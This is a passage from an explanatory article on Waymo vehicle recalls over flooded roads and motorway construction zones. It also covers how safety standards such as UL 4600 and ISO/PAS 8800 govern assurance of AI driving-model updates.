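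Slowing down is the mildest fallback, and it may not be enough. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this fault. Because the car had already detected the hazard, retraining the detector would not have stopped it from driving on. Slowing down helps mainly when it gives the car time to get a better view or to stop.

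For the flooding, Waymo took a stronger interim measure by stopping its cars from operating at times and places with a high risk of floods on faster roads. Austin had asked for a similar restriction, with no Waymo cars on the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Shrinking the operational design domain is the one repair that needs no evidence about the model, since a car that isn't on the road can't pass a bus. But Austin's restriction would also have removed the service for over eight hours of every school day, including the commute.

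### A second repair that came undone

Waymo's recall over motorway construction zones followed a similar course, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had added mitigations, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

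The April measures may have worked for closures like those in Phoenix. A closure in another city, marked by cones in the next lane, was a different kind of case, and a test built from the Phoenix events would probably not have included it. Waymo then restricted motorway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

The report attributes the incidents to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". As in the school-bus case, this leaves unclear how much of the fault lay in planning and how much in perception. The remedy addresses both by improving recognition of the zones, changing the priorities, and slowing the car when it detects that it may be in one. Such a broad repair is sensible when the cause is uncertain, but even if the incidents stop, outsiders won't learn which part of the repair mattered.

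### What safety standards ask for

The main standards for this work call for a safety case rather than a score. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose principal author was Koopman, is built around safety cases. When a model changes, the company has to work out which claims the change affects and renew the evidence for them. It also has to track indicators on the road that would show a claim to be false.

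ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements on the model and its data, tests against those requirements, an assurance argument linking them, and monitoring after release. Two older standards still apply. ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, requires an impact analysis before anyone approves a change. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in the dark, and also calls for monitoring in the field.

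None of these documents specifies how many clean encounters are enough or how many update regressions are acceptable. The company sets those limits and has to defend them. This is reasonable because a tolerable rate depends on the hazard, but it also means a well-organised safety case can contain a weak target.

Legal requirements are limited. Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156 require manufacturers to have an approved process for software updates, which must record the approved systems that each update affects. In the United States, UL 4600 and the ISO standards are largely voluntary. NHTSA does not approve new vehicle systems in advance, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with its rules.

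A claim for the school-bus fix might be that the car passes fewer than one in 10,000 stopped buses with active signals. Supporting that claim would require 30,000 independent encounters without a violation on the new software, a separate check for each type of bus and road layout, and a count of wrong answers from remote workers. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for much of this evidence, including the number of stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered, the results and pass criteria of every relevant test, and the date and version of every relevant software change.
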